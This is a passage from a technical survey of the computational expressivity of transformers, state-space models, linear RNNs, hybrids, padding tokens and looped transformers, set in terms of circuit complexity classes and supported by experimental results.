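A graph with V points takes V − 1 steps. Dutta and colleagues see a substantial advantage over the usual implementations, which take time proportional to V² or to E + V log V, but they count each step as a single operation. Every "token" is a vector that contains a whole row of the table, and each step updates all the distances and compares all the unvisited points, so the total work has not shrunk. The result also doesn't contradict the lower bound of Amiri and colleagues, who spell out the list of arrows bit by bit, while here a single lookup returns the lengths of all the arrows that leave a point.

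Dutta and colleagues also use the depth-first search to compute the Strahler number of a tree, which measures how heavily it branches. For the tree of an arithmetic expression, this number is related to how many registers a computer needs to evaluate the expression. A four-layer decoder finds the Strahler number in 2n − 1 steps. Ganardi and Lohrey proved in 2026 that for binary trees this problem is NC1-complete, like the S5 word problem.

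The number of layers also matters when a model uses a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) measures a model's size as the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits per number. For depth-first search on dense graphs with N points, this size must grow at least as fast as N² if the model has one layer, but N log N is enough with two. Each layer after the second doubles the distance over which the model can check, before every move, whether one point is reachable from another.

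## State tracking in state-space models and other recurrent variants, 2024 to 2026

A transformer can get past the TC0 limit with a chain of thought, by writing its current state into the context as tokens. A recurrent network keeps its state in a vector, so it needs no extra tokens. Even a one-layer RNN can run any finite automaton, and can therefore solve the S5 word problem, which is to compute the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. But each update applies a nonlinear function to the previous state, so the updates have to be computed one after another, which makes training on long sequences slow.

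State-space models, of which S4 and Mamba are the best known, remove the nonlinear function from the update. At step t they compute

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where hₜ is the state, bₜ is a vector that depends on the current token, and Aₜ is the transition matrix. Two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine them in pairs, with the same tree of rounds as for the rearrangements. The developers of S4 suggested that these models track state as well as an RNN does. That would have made them both easy to train and more expressive than transformers.

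### Why S4 and Mamba stay within TC0

This hope was mistaken, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). Written out in full, the state is a sum:

hₜ = bₜ + Aₜbₜ₋₁ + AₜAₜ₋₁bₜ₋₂ + …

A TC0 circuit can add up all these terms, so the only remaining step is to compute the products of transition matrices. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one fixed matrix, which TC0 circuits can compute. In Mamba the matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number. Multiplying n of these matrices only requires multiplying n numbers for each entry, which TC0 circuits can also do. With log precision and a fixed number of layers, neither model can therefore solve the S5 word problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. The earlier argument that S4 can simulate any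 RNN assumed an unlimited number of layers.

The same limit applies to following a chess game if each move is given only as its starting and target squares. With a rook and four queens lined up on the back row, a fixed sequence of 12 moves swaps any two of the five pieces, so a list of moves can encode any sequence of rearrangements of them. The usual notation also names the piece that moves, which may make the task easier.

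Merrill and colleagues then trained models on the word problems of three groups, each with 60 elements. One was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The other two were A5, the even rearrangements of five objects, and A4 × Z5, which combines even rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. Order matters in both, but only A5's word problem is NC1-complete. The models had to give the running result at every position, and the researchers recorded how many layers the models needed to exceed 90% accuracy.

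One layer was enough at every length tested for an RNN and for IDS4, a variant of S4 that computes a full transition matrix from each token. On A5, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, as the theorem predicts. But the same happened on A4 × Z5, which is in TC0. Either these models can't express everything in TC0, or training didn't find the solution, so the A5 result is not clear evidence for the theorem. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer on these two problems, and often needed fewer.

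### A transition of minus one

Mamba also fails at parity, even though parity is in TC0. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that Mamba fails because the entries in its transition matrices lie between 0 and 1, so an old value can fade but never change sign.

A recurrent model can compute parity with a single number h as its state if negative transitions are allowed. It leaves h unchanged when it reads a 0 and replaces h with −h + 1 when it reads a 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If h starts at 0, the string 01101 gives the states 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the string has an odd number of 1s.

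With a transition of 0.5 instead of −1, a long run of 1s would produce the states 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, .... The state approaches 2 and eventually stops changing because of rounding, while the parity continues to alternate. Grazzi and colleagues prove that this happens in every linear RNN with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers unless some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. A negative eigenvalue reverses the direction, and a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation.

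The fix is to replace each number s in the diagonal with 2s − 1, which extends the range to between −1 and 1 without increasing the computation required. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's score from 0 to 1 on parity, but only from 0.10 to 0.24 on bracket-free arithmetic modulo a small number.

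A recurrent model whose transition matrix is real and diagonal can't count modulo 3 at fixed precision. Multiplying by −1 repeatedly gives a cycle of two, but a cycle of three requires a rotation by a third of a turn. Earlier versions of Mamba had dropped complex numbers from the transitions because they didn't help with language, but *Mamba-3* (2026) brought them back to improve state tracking. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports that Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100% on parity and 95% on counting modulo 3. When the rotations were the same for every token, and so tracked only how many tokens had passed, it scored 4% and 1%.

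### Reflections and five objects

Solving the S5 word problem requires matrices that do not commute. Neither repair provides them, because multiplications by −1 and rotations of a plane give the same result in any order.

Suppose the state is a list of the objects in their current order, starting with (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Swapping the first two objects gives (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), and then shifting the last object to the front gives (5, 2, 1, 3, 4). Each rearrangement is a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in every row and column, so a linear RNN that uses these matrices as its transitions solves the problem with a state of five numbers.

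Computing a full matrix for every token is expensive, since a state with 128 entries would need 16,384 numbers. DeltaNet, a linear RNN from 2021, uses a cheaper form:

A = I − βkkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the token determines the number β and the unit vector k. For k = (1, −1)/√2, setting β = 1 replaces both entries of a two-number state with their average, which erases the difference between them. Setting β = 2 swaps the entries. The original DeltaNet restricts β to values between 0 and 1, so it can't swap them. Doubling the range to between 0 and 2 makes swaps possible because the matrix can then have a negative eigenvalue.

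Grazzi and colleagues tested this on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. When the input contained only swaps, a single layer of the modified DeltaNet learned the task fully, while five layers of the original barely generalised beyond the training length. With arbitrary rearrangements, no model got complete sequences of even 30 rearrangements right. A rearrangement that moves all five objects can take four swaps, as the shift does, but the model can apply only one reflection per token. When each rearrangement was spread over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 50 rearrangements.

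*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) instead applies several such matrices for each token. With m matrices per token, one layer can handle any rearrangement that moves at most m + 1 objects, so four are enough for S5. The running time of the recurrence grows in proportion to m. For three objects, one layer with two matrices per token learned the task, while DeltaNet, which uses one matrix per token, needed three layers. Siems and colleagues prove that two DeltaNet layers are enough for this task, so here too training needed more depth than the theory requires.

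A linear RNN with enough reflections per token can recognise any regular language at fixed precision. In the construction by Grazzi and colleagues, the number of layers doesn't depend on the input length, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of states in the language's automaton. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds reflections to Mamba-3's rotations and reports better tracking of five objects.

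### What richer transitions cost

These linear models can go beyond TC0 and still run in close to logarithmic depth. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, place all of them in PNC1, a class between NC1 and L. Problems in PNC1 have circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, and the answer is "yes" if the final number is positive. A tree that multiplies transition matrices in pairs is such a circuit. Because the numbers can become long, ordinary two-input gates need slightly more depth, about log n · log* n. The factor log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm to get from n down to 1, is at most 5 for any input a computer could store.

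| Model | Transition | Solves only problems in | Can solve a complete problem for |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | The same matrix at every step | TC0 | – |
| Mamba | Diagonal, depends on the token | TC0 | – |
| Permutation-diagonal models | Moves entries around and rescales them | NC1 | NC1 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Diagonal plus a product of two vectors | PNC1 | PNC1 |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | Nonlinear | L | L |
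| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | Nonlinear | P | P |

A complete problem for PNC1 is to multiply a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1, and to decide whether a particular entry of the product is positive. Four layers of DeltaNet or of RWKV-7, a related model, can solve this problem.

Nonlinear RNNs can solve harder problems, but they need much deeper circuits. Merrill and colleagues use a graph in which at most one arrow leaves each point, with the arrows listed in the order of their starting points. An RNN can follow a path by remembering the current point and, when it reads an arrow that starts there, replacing that point with the one the arrow leads to. Following such a path is an L-complete problem, and the best circuits known for such problems have depth proportional to (log n)². For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20, while its square is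 256 to 400. For RNNs with polynomial precision, even polylogarithmic depth is not enough unless NC equals P.

In their experiments, all the models trained on graphs of up to 100 points were accurate at those sizes. On graphs of 101 to 300 points, only the nonlinear RNN stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 all got much worse. Like the earlier experiments with and without a chain of thought, this is weak evidence about expressivity, because it mainly tests how well the models generalise to longer inputs.

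Full transition matrices also require more arithmetic than diagonal ones. Combining two 32 × 32 diagonal matrices takes 32 multiplications, while the standard method for two full matrices of that size takes 32,768. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) limits this arithmetic by giving a transformer a small recurrent component with a state of 4 to 32 numbers. Each token has its own transition matrix, and every transformer layer receives a copy of the resulting state. Since the matrices depend only on the input tokens, the model can compute all the states before the first layer runs. With L layers and T tokens, the depth is therefore about L + log T, compared with about L log T if each layer had a recurrence that depended on the previous layer. For 32 layers and a million tokens, that is about 52 rounds instead of 640.

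Two states are enough for parity. For S5, Mohri uses one state for each of the 120 rearrangements, although the list of five objects above would also work. The whole model stays within PNC1, and within NC1 if its precision is finite. Solving one NC1-complete problem doesn't mean the model can solve every problem in NC1, because it may be unable to carry out the reductions. Mohri's parity result separates the model only from transformers with hard attention, since softmax transformers can compute parity. The advantage over softmax transformers depends on the S5 word problem and on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

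### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Attention is better at recall than recurrence because a recurrent state has a fixed size and can't store an arbitrarily long input for later lookup. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration in which a full attention layer stores 512 MiB for a context of 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting factor to DeltaNet.

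Hybrid models alternate recurrent and attention layers, and can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a long list of bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a sequence of swaps between the variables. The task is to find the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps, as in a program that exchanges variables and then reads from an array. Recurrent layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can then look up the bit. Alternatively, attention can fetch the five bits first, and recurrent layers can then swap them. A transformer can't solve this problem for every number of swaps unless TC0 equals NC1. An RNN can't solve it for every list because its state is too small, and this limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

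If the input also contains polynomially many padding tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1. Attention layers carry out the reduction in Barrington's theorem, and recurrent layers compose the resulting permutations. Some limits remain without padding. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers two successive lookups, where the first result determines where to look next. If the tables have n entries, a hybrid with only one attention layer must grow at least in proportion to √n. Adding a retrieval layer removes this requirement.

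In small experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the hybrid was nearly perfect on swaps, recall and the combined task. Without negative eigenvalues, its recall did not decline, but its accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% with 128 swaps and 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, in which three-quarters of the layers were recurrent, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. It's unclear how much of this gain comes from state tracking. Running code is the standard example of a task that needs state tracking, yet the hybrid scored lower on code after the main training phase, at 17.1 against 19.6. After a further phase it was slightly ahead, at 32.9 against 32.1. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that a more expressive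 model can learn a larger share of the many small tasks that text contains.

Grazzi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet with and without negative eigenvalues. The version with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematics better but general validation text slightly worse. Several large hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues, so at fixed precision those layers can't compute parity on their own.

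## Padding tokens: more parallel workspace at the same depth, 2023 to 2026

Padding tokens are tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. Every layer still computes a vector at each of them, and later positions can use those vectors. Padding therefore gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel, whereas chain of thought and recurrence let it build on its earlier results.

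A decoder that has read K tokens normally computes K vectors per layer before it writes the next token. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) considered this number arbitrary. They appended M copies of a learned pause token to the input, so that the model computed K + M vectors per layer, and ignored the model's output until the last pause token.

"Think Before You Speak" (2023) trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pause tokens inserted at a random 10% of positions. It then fine-tuned them on each task with 10 or 50 pause tokens before the answer. The larger model beat a standard one on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, and by 8 points on common-sense questions. On school mathematics it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

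Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the mathematics score. Models with pauses only in pretraining improved clearly on just two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra positions at answer time.

### Three entries that add up to zero

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies a problem in which extra positions have an obvious use. In its version of 3SUM, the input is a list of digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit when carries are ignored. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both digits, and dropping the carry leaves 0.

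Attention compares positions in pairs, while a list of 12 entries contains 220 triples. Dots let the model split up the search for a matching triple. Each dot handles one pair of entries, so four entries need six dots and 12 entries need 66. For example, one dot adds 10 and 73 in the first layer to get 83. In the next layer, it checks the list for 27, the entry that would complete the triple. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

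Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples with three-digit entries. When inputs had six entries, it learned the task with or without dots. When they had 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it stayed close to guessing, at 66%, even after five times as many training steps.

The dots hold intermediate results. When the researchers froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer from fewer dots, accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task that needs no dots, 2% of them were enough for a perfect score.

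To learn to use the dots, the models needed examples with the sums of all pairs written out in place of the dots, which made up half of the training set. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Examples with a serial chain, in which each step depends on the one before, did not help either. The gap between 100% and 66% therefore reflects the demonstrations as well as the extra positions. It is also not clearly a gap in expressivity. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough calculation, which they consider unrealistic in practice, that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 entries.

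Padding can also help when the end of the input determines how to read the beginning. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but a shift had altered every digit and only the last token identified the shift. A decoder cannot reprocess earlier positions after reading that token. When the entries were repeated after it, interspersed with dots, accuracy rose from 79% to 94%, compared with 95% for a written chain of thought.

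### One token for every assignment

Polynomially many padding tokens cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, because the padded input is still polynomially long and the circuit simulation still applies. Pfau and colleagues left open whether padding reaches all of TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that padded transformers of fixed depth, with log precision and attention that averages over ties, recognise exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

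The proof uses the logic with majority quantifiers, whose sentences describe exactly these problems. If a sentence has k variables, there are nᵏ ways to assign input positions to them, and the construction reserves one padding token for each. For example, with ten positions numbered from 0 to 9 and three variables, token 347 assigns position 7 to the first variable, 4 to the second and 3 to the third. At each padding token, the transformer computes these values by division with remainder and then retrieves the symbols at those positions.

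Each layer evaluates one more level of the sentence, at all tokens simultaneously. The following sentence means that some b comes before some a:

∃k ∃l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

For the string aba, with positions numbered from 1, there are nine padding tokens, one for each pair (k, l).

1. **Inner condition.** It is true only at token (3, 2).
2. **∃l.** Each token averages over the three tokens with the same k. The tokens with k = 3 get 1/3 and the others get 0. A share above 1/6 means that at least one case is true, so the tokens with k = 3 now all hold "true".
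3. **∃k.** Each token averages over the three tokens with the same l. All nine get 1/3, so the sentence is true.

"For all" requires a share above 5/6 here, and "for at least half" requires a share of at least 1/2. The number of layers depends only on the sentence, not on the input length. In a decoder, tokens cannot read later ones, so each layer gets its own copy of the tokens and reads the previous copy.

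Each additional variable multiplies the number of tokens by n. A direct translation of 3SUM with 12 entries would use 12³ = 1,728 tokens. The method with one dot per pair needs fewer because attention can search for the third entry.

Padding also lets a transformer carry out reductions. One block of padding tokens computes the first symbol of the rewritten input, another block computes the second, and so on. Further layers then solve the rewritten problem, reading only the last token of each block. Without padding, a long rewritten input might not fit. A padded model that can solve one complete problem for a class, and can compute the necessary reductions, can solve every problem in that class. The NC1 result of Merrill and colleagues for padded hybrids needs this step, but the TC0 proof doesn't. Reductions also help show what padding can do when combined with loops. *Looped Transformers*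 (2026) explains that padding supplies the workspace in this combination, while repetition supplies the sequential depth.

### Why dots cannot replace a written chain

A model can process all its padding tokens at once because they are fixed in advance. This makes padding much faster than a chain of thought, but it also means that nothing computed in the top layer can be fed back into the bottom one. A 40-layer model runs only 40 layers in sequence, however many padding tokens it is given.

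Transformers can solve every problem in P with a written chain of polynomial length, but only those in TC0 with polynomially many padding tokens. If TC0 and P differ, no fixed transformer with polynomial padding can evaluate arbitrary circuits, or solve any other P-complete problem, at every length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can solve the S5 word problem either, although one that writes a chain of linear length can. Padding can replace a chain of logarithmic length, because transformers with such chains can solve only problems in TC0.

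### Whether padding is necessary

Padding would add nothing if unpadded transformers already covered all of TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that padding helps a weaker model, which uses a constant number of bits per number and vectors of length proportional to log n. These transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 with polynomial padding, and only a strict subset of them without padding.

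In their construction, each gate and wire of a circuit has its own padding token. Two layers evaluate one level of the circuit. The first copies gate outputs to the wires, and the second combines them at the next gates. The chain-of-thought construction of Li and colleagues also uses a token for each gate, but the model has to generate these tokens one after another.

The gap exists because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate an unpadded transformer, while some AC0 problems need larger circuits. The standard examples are arbitrary lookup tables, so the theorem doesn't show that padding helps with any natural task. The theorem also allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the position encodings, so the padding tokens aren't entirely blank and can supply parts of the table.

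If one simple procedure must generate the transformers for every input length n, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and 2^((log n)ᶜ) padding tokens, where c is a constant. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, that is 2¹⁰⁰ tokens.

At log precision, they show that padding gives exactly TC0 but could not prove that unpadded models fall short of it. If the transformer may differ for each input length, unpadded models do fall short, because Li and colleagues had already shown that transformers with vectors of logarithmic length are strictly weaker than those with vectors of polynomial length. For uniform transformers the question is open. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded models fall short here too, unless circuits of one fixed polynomial size can solve every problem in the class. They add that nobody knows how much padding a given problem requires.

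Svete and colleagues found that padded transformers are much less sensitive to design choices than unpadded ones, provided that each vector has at least about log n bits in total:

| Design choice | Effect on a polynomially padded transformer |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic instead of constant precision | Raises the class from AC0 to TC0 |
| Precision beyond logarithmic | None |
| Longer vectors | None |
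| Softmax instead of averaging hard attention | None |
| Number of layers that grows with the input | Raises the class further |

Bits are therefore more useful for making each number more precise than for making the vector longer. A constant number of entries with log n bits each gives TC0, while log n entries with a constant number of bits each give only AC0. These results assume fixed-point numbers and may not hold for the floating-point numbers that real models use.

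They also do not cover unique hard attention. Transformers with this kind of attention cannot compute parity with polynomially many dots, but Amiri and colleagues show that exponentially many are enough. The group also trained ordinary transformers on parity with dots, and the dots did not help with longer strings.

London and Kanade got a two-layer transformer with padding to learn parity, but only by training it with hints. Models trained on the final answer alone never beat chance at any length. The hints trained the model to compute, at the jth padding token, whether the input contained at least j 1s, as in the circuit that computes parity by counting. A decoder without padding, which received the running parities as hints instead, had fallen to chance by 100 bits. Removing its causal mask, so that every position could read the whole input, gave near-perfect accuracy up to about 200 bits,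 and padding worked better still. Padding may therefore help partly by giving a decoder more positions that can read the entire input.

### Tests on deployed language models

In 2023, tests on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 found no benefit from filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that many newer models did benefit, without special training. The models saw ten worked examples and then had to answer immediately. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer. Stating the problem five times instead had the same effect.

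The results for generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations varied more between models:

| Model | Problem stated once | With counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

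Prompt wording does not explain the gain for Opus 4.5. On the competition problems, it scored 46% when told to expect filler but given none, and 50% when given filler without an explanation. Dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well as counting. Very long filler often lowered the scores again. Greenblatt notes that the gains might come entirely from better arithmetic, even on the competition problems.

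In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so the benefit depends strongly on the task. Filler before the question didn't help.

Brauer and colleagues examined what the models computed by applying the output stage to vectors from inside the network, which shows the token each vector most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the sum did not.

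The model also uses the vectors stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took questions that add a number to one fact and replaced the vectors at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The dots seem to add width rather than depth. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the token that stated it. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions.

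But not every gain from filler comes from this kind of parallel work. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. They found gains of up to 13 percentage points, though the best filler depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the fillers that helped most without examples did harm with ten, and vice versa. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on examples gave that model a benefit that lasted at test time.

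Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained, so in that case the filler cannot have served as workspace for the problem.

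## Depth that grows with the input: looped transformers and NC, 2022 to 2026

Padding does not increase a transformer's depth, but many problems just above TC0 need only slightly more depth. For example, combining a sequence of rearrangements in a tree takes one more round each time the sequence doubles in length. A transformer that gained a few layers at each doubling could therefore solve the S5 word problem at every length.

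A looped transformer, a design Dehghani and colleagues proposed in 2018, can grow deeper on longer inputs without new weights by repeating the same block of layers more times.

### Combining the steps of an automaton

Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that the tree of rounds works for every finite automaton. The transformer combines tables that list where each state leads, instead of combining rearrangements.

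A robot on a row of three cells moves left or right and stays put when it hits a wall. "Right" takes it from cell 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 3, written 233. "Left" is 112. For the moves right, right, left, right, the first pair combines into 333 and the second into 223. Combining these gives 333, so the robot ends in cell 3 wherever it started. For a sequence of T symbols, a number of layers proportional to log T is enough, and the size of the vectors only needs to grow with the number of states.

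Many automata need even less depth. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem breaks an automaton down into simple components. Unless these include a group like the rearrangements of five objects, they are counters and memory units that the input can reset, and one transformer layer can simulate each. The number of layers then depends on the automaton but not on the input length. Two layers are enough for the robot, however many cells there are. If constant depth were also enough for the automata that do include such a group, TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

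Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. But training was unstable, and accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. The results show that training can find solutions with far fewer layers than steps, but they don't show that these solutions use the trees in the proof.

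### Layers as rounds of communication

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compared transformers with massively parallel computation, a standard model of large computing clusters. In this model, the input is spread over many machines, each with room for only a small part of it. In every round, each machine can compute any function of its own data and exchange messages that fit in its memory.

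A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R such rounds, and a number of rounds proportional to L can simulate L transformer layers. The construction needs vectors whose length grows roughly with the fourth power of each machine's memory, so it is only interesting if that memory is smaller than the fourth root of the input length. Otherwise, one vector could hold the whole input.

This correspondence turns known cluster algorithms into transformers. For example, a transformer can find the connected parts of an undirected graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected points. A widely used conjecture states that a cluster needs about log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2 points, which suggests that this number of layers is close to the minimum. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities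 via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to a broader class of parallelisable graph problems. Logarithmic depth is enough for all of them if the model has pause tokens, and a similar conjecture implies that they can't all be solved with much less depth.

Sanford and colleagues also studied a task that looks sequential, following k hops through a string. In baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the last b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. Once each position has found where one hop leads, it can copy the result stored there to obtain two hops, then four, then eight, so a transformer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each.

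Trained models showed almost the same pattern on strings of 100 letters. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16, the most that Sanford and colleagues tested. To follow k hops in a string of length N, recurrent networks, including Mamba, need either k layers or a state that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶. A one-layer transformer with a chain of thought has to write at least k tokens unless it is similarly large.

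### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues' construction needs different weights for each input length n and leaves out residual connections. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both restrictions. For any regular language, they construct a looped transformer with fixed weights that repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine more layers.

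Most of the block is used to calculate which positions should combine their results in each round, since the same weights run every time. This requires division with remainder, which Merrill and Sabharwal show how to do in seven layers. If each layer can have its own weights, the round number can be built in, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. For 1,000 tokens, that is 45 layers instead of 89.

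By the same formula, a 32-layer model can recognize any regular language on inputs of up to 64 tokens, and an 80-layer model on inputs of up to about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round the logarithm up.) These figures are guaranteed minimums, and a construction that needs fewer layers might handle much longer inputs.

Trained models did reach further. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, with lengths up to 1,024, and measured the length up to which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. With a vector length of 512, the number of layers needed for length n was about

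4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

This implies that a 24-layer model can handle inputs of about 310 tokens, while the construction guarantees only 16. But the required depth grows at a similar rate, with each doubling of the input length taking 4.8 extra layers in training and four in the construction.

Making the model wider helped much less. With six layers and vectors of length w, the models could handle about 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 tokens, so doubling the vector length added only about seven tokens. If this trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of length around 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer one, though this is a long extrapolation from four widths between 128 and 1,024. The trend agrees with the theory, since a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially.

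### Repeated squaring on six points

Logarithmic looping is also enough to decide whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way arrows, a problem that is complete for NL. An example is deciding whether a path leads from A to F given six points and the arrows A→B, B→C, C→A, C→D, D→E and E→F.

The model records which points are reachable from each point in at most one step, then in at most two, four and eight:

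| From | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E | all six |
| B | B, C | A, B, C, D | all six | all six |
| C | A, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | all six | all six |
| D | D, E | D, E, F | D, E, F | D, E, F |
| E | E, F | E, F | E, F | E, F |
| F | F | F | F | F |

The path from A to F has five arrows, so it first appears in the last column, after three rounds of doubling. The method is called repeated squaring because each round multiplies a table of 0s and 1s by itself, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition.

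In the transformer, each of the n² input tokens stands for a pair of points, and each of n³ padding tokens stands for a triple. A round takes two layers:

- The token for (i, k, j) checks whether the previous table allows both i to reach k and k to reach j.
- The token for (i, j) averages over all k and records "reachable" if at least one of those checks succeeded.

In the third round, the tokens for (A, k, F) hold "true" when k is B, C, D or E. The average is 4/6, so the token for (A, F) changes to "reachable".

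The example takes 216 padding tokens and 24 layers, including 17 to set up the table and one to read the answer. By the same count, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Reaching the second limit, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded, would take about 10²⁸ padding tokens. Even 128 points take 2.1 million, so padding limits this method long before depth does.

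### Loops and padding together

Padding alone gives exactly TC0, and adding loops gives the classes defined by deeper circuits. TCd is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)^d, and ACd is the same without majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in their paper on padding that, for every d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomial padding and on the order of (log n)^d loops recognise exactly the problems in uniform TCd.

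The proof of one direction is short. A TC0 circuit can simulate one pass through the repeated block, so stacking (log n)^d copies of that circuit gives a TCd circuit.

The other direction uses complete problems. Any problem in NL reduces to the arrow problem, and a padded transformer of fixed depth can carry out the reduction. Logarithmically many loops then solve the arrow problem, which is enough for all of NL. NL covers everything a machine can compute in logarithmic memory, including the circuits of a uniform family. The transformer can therefore write out the TCd circuit for its input length in its padding tokens.

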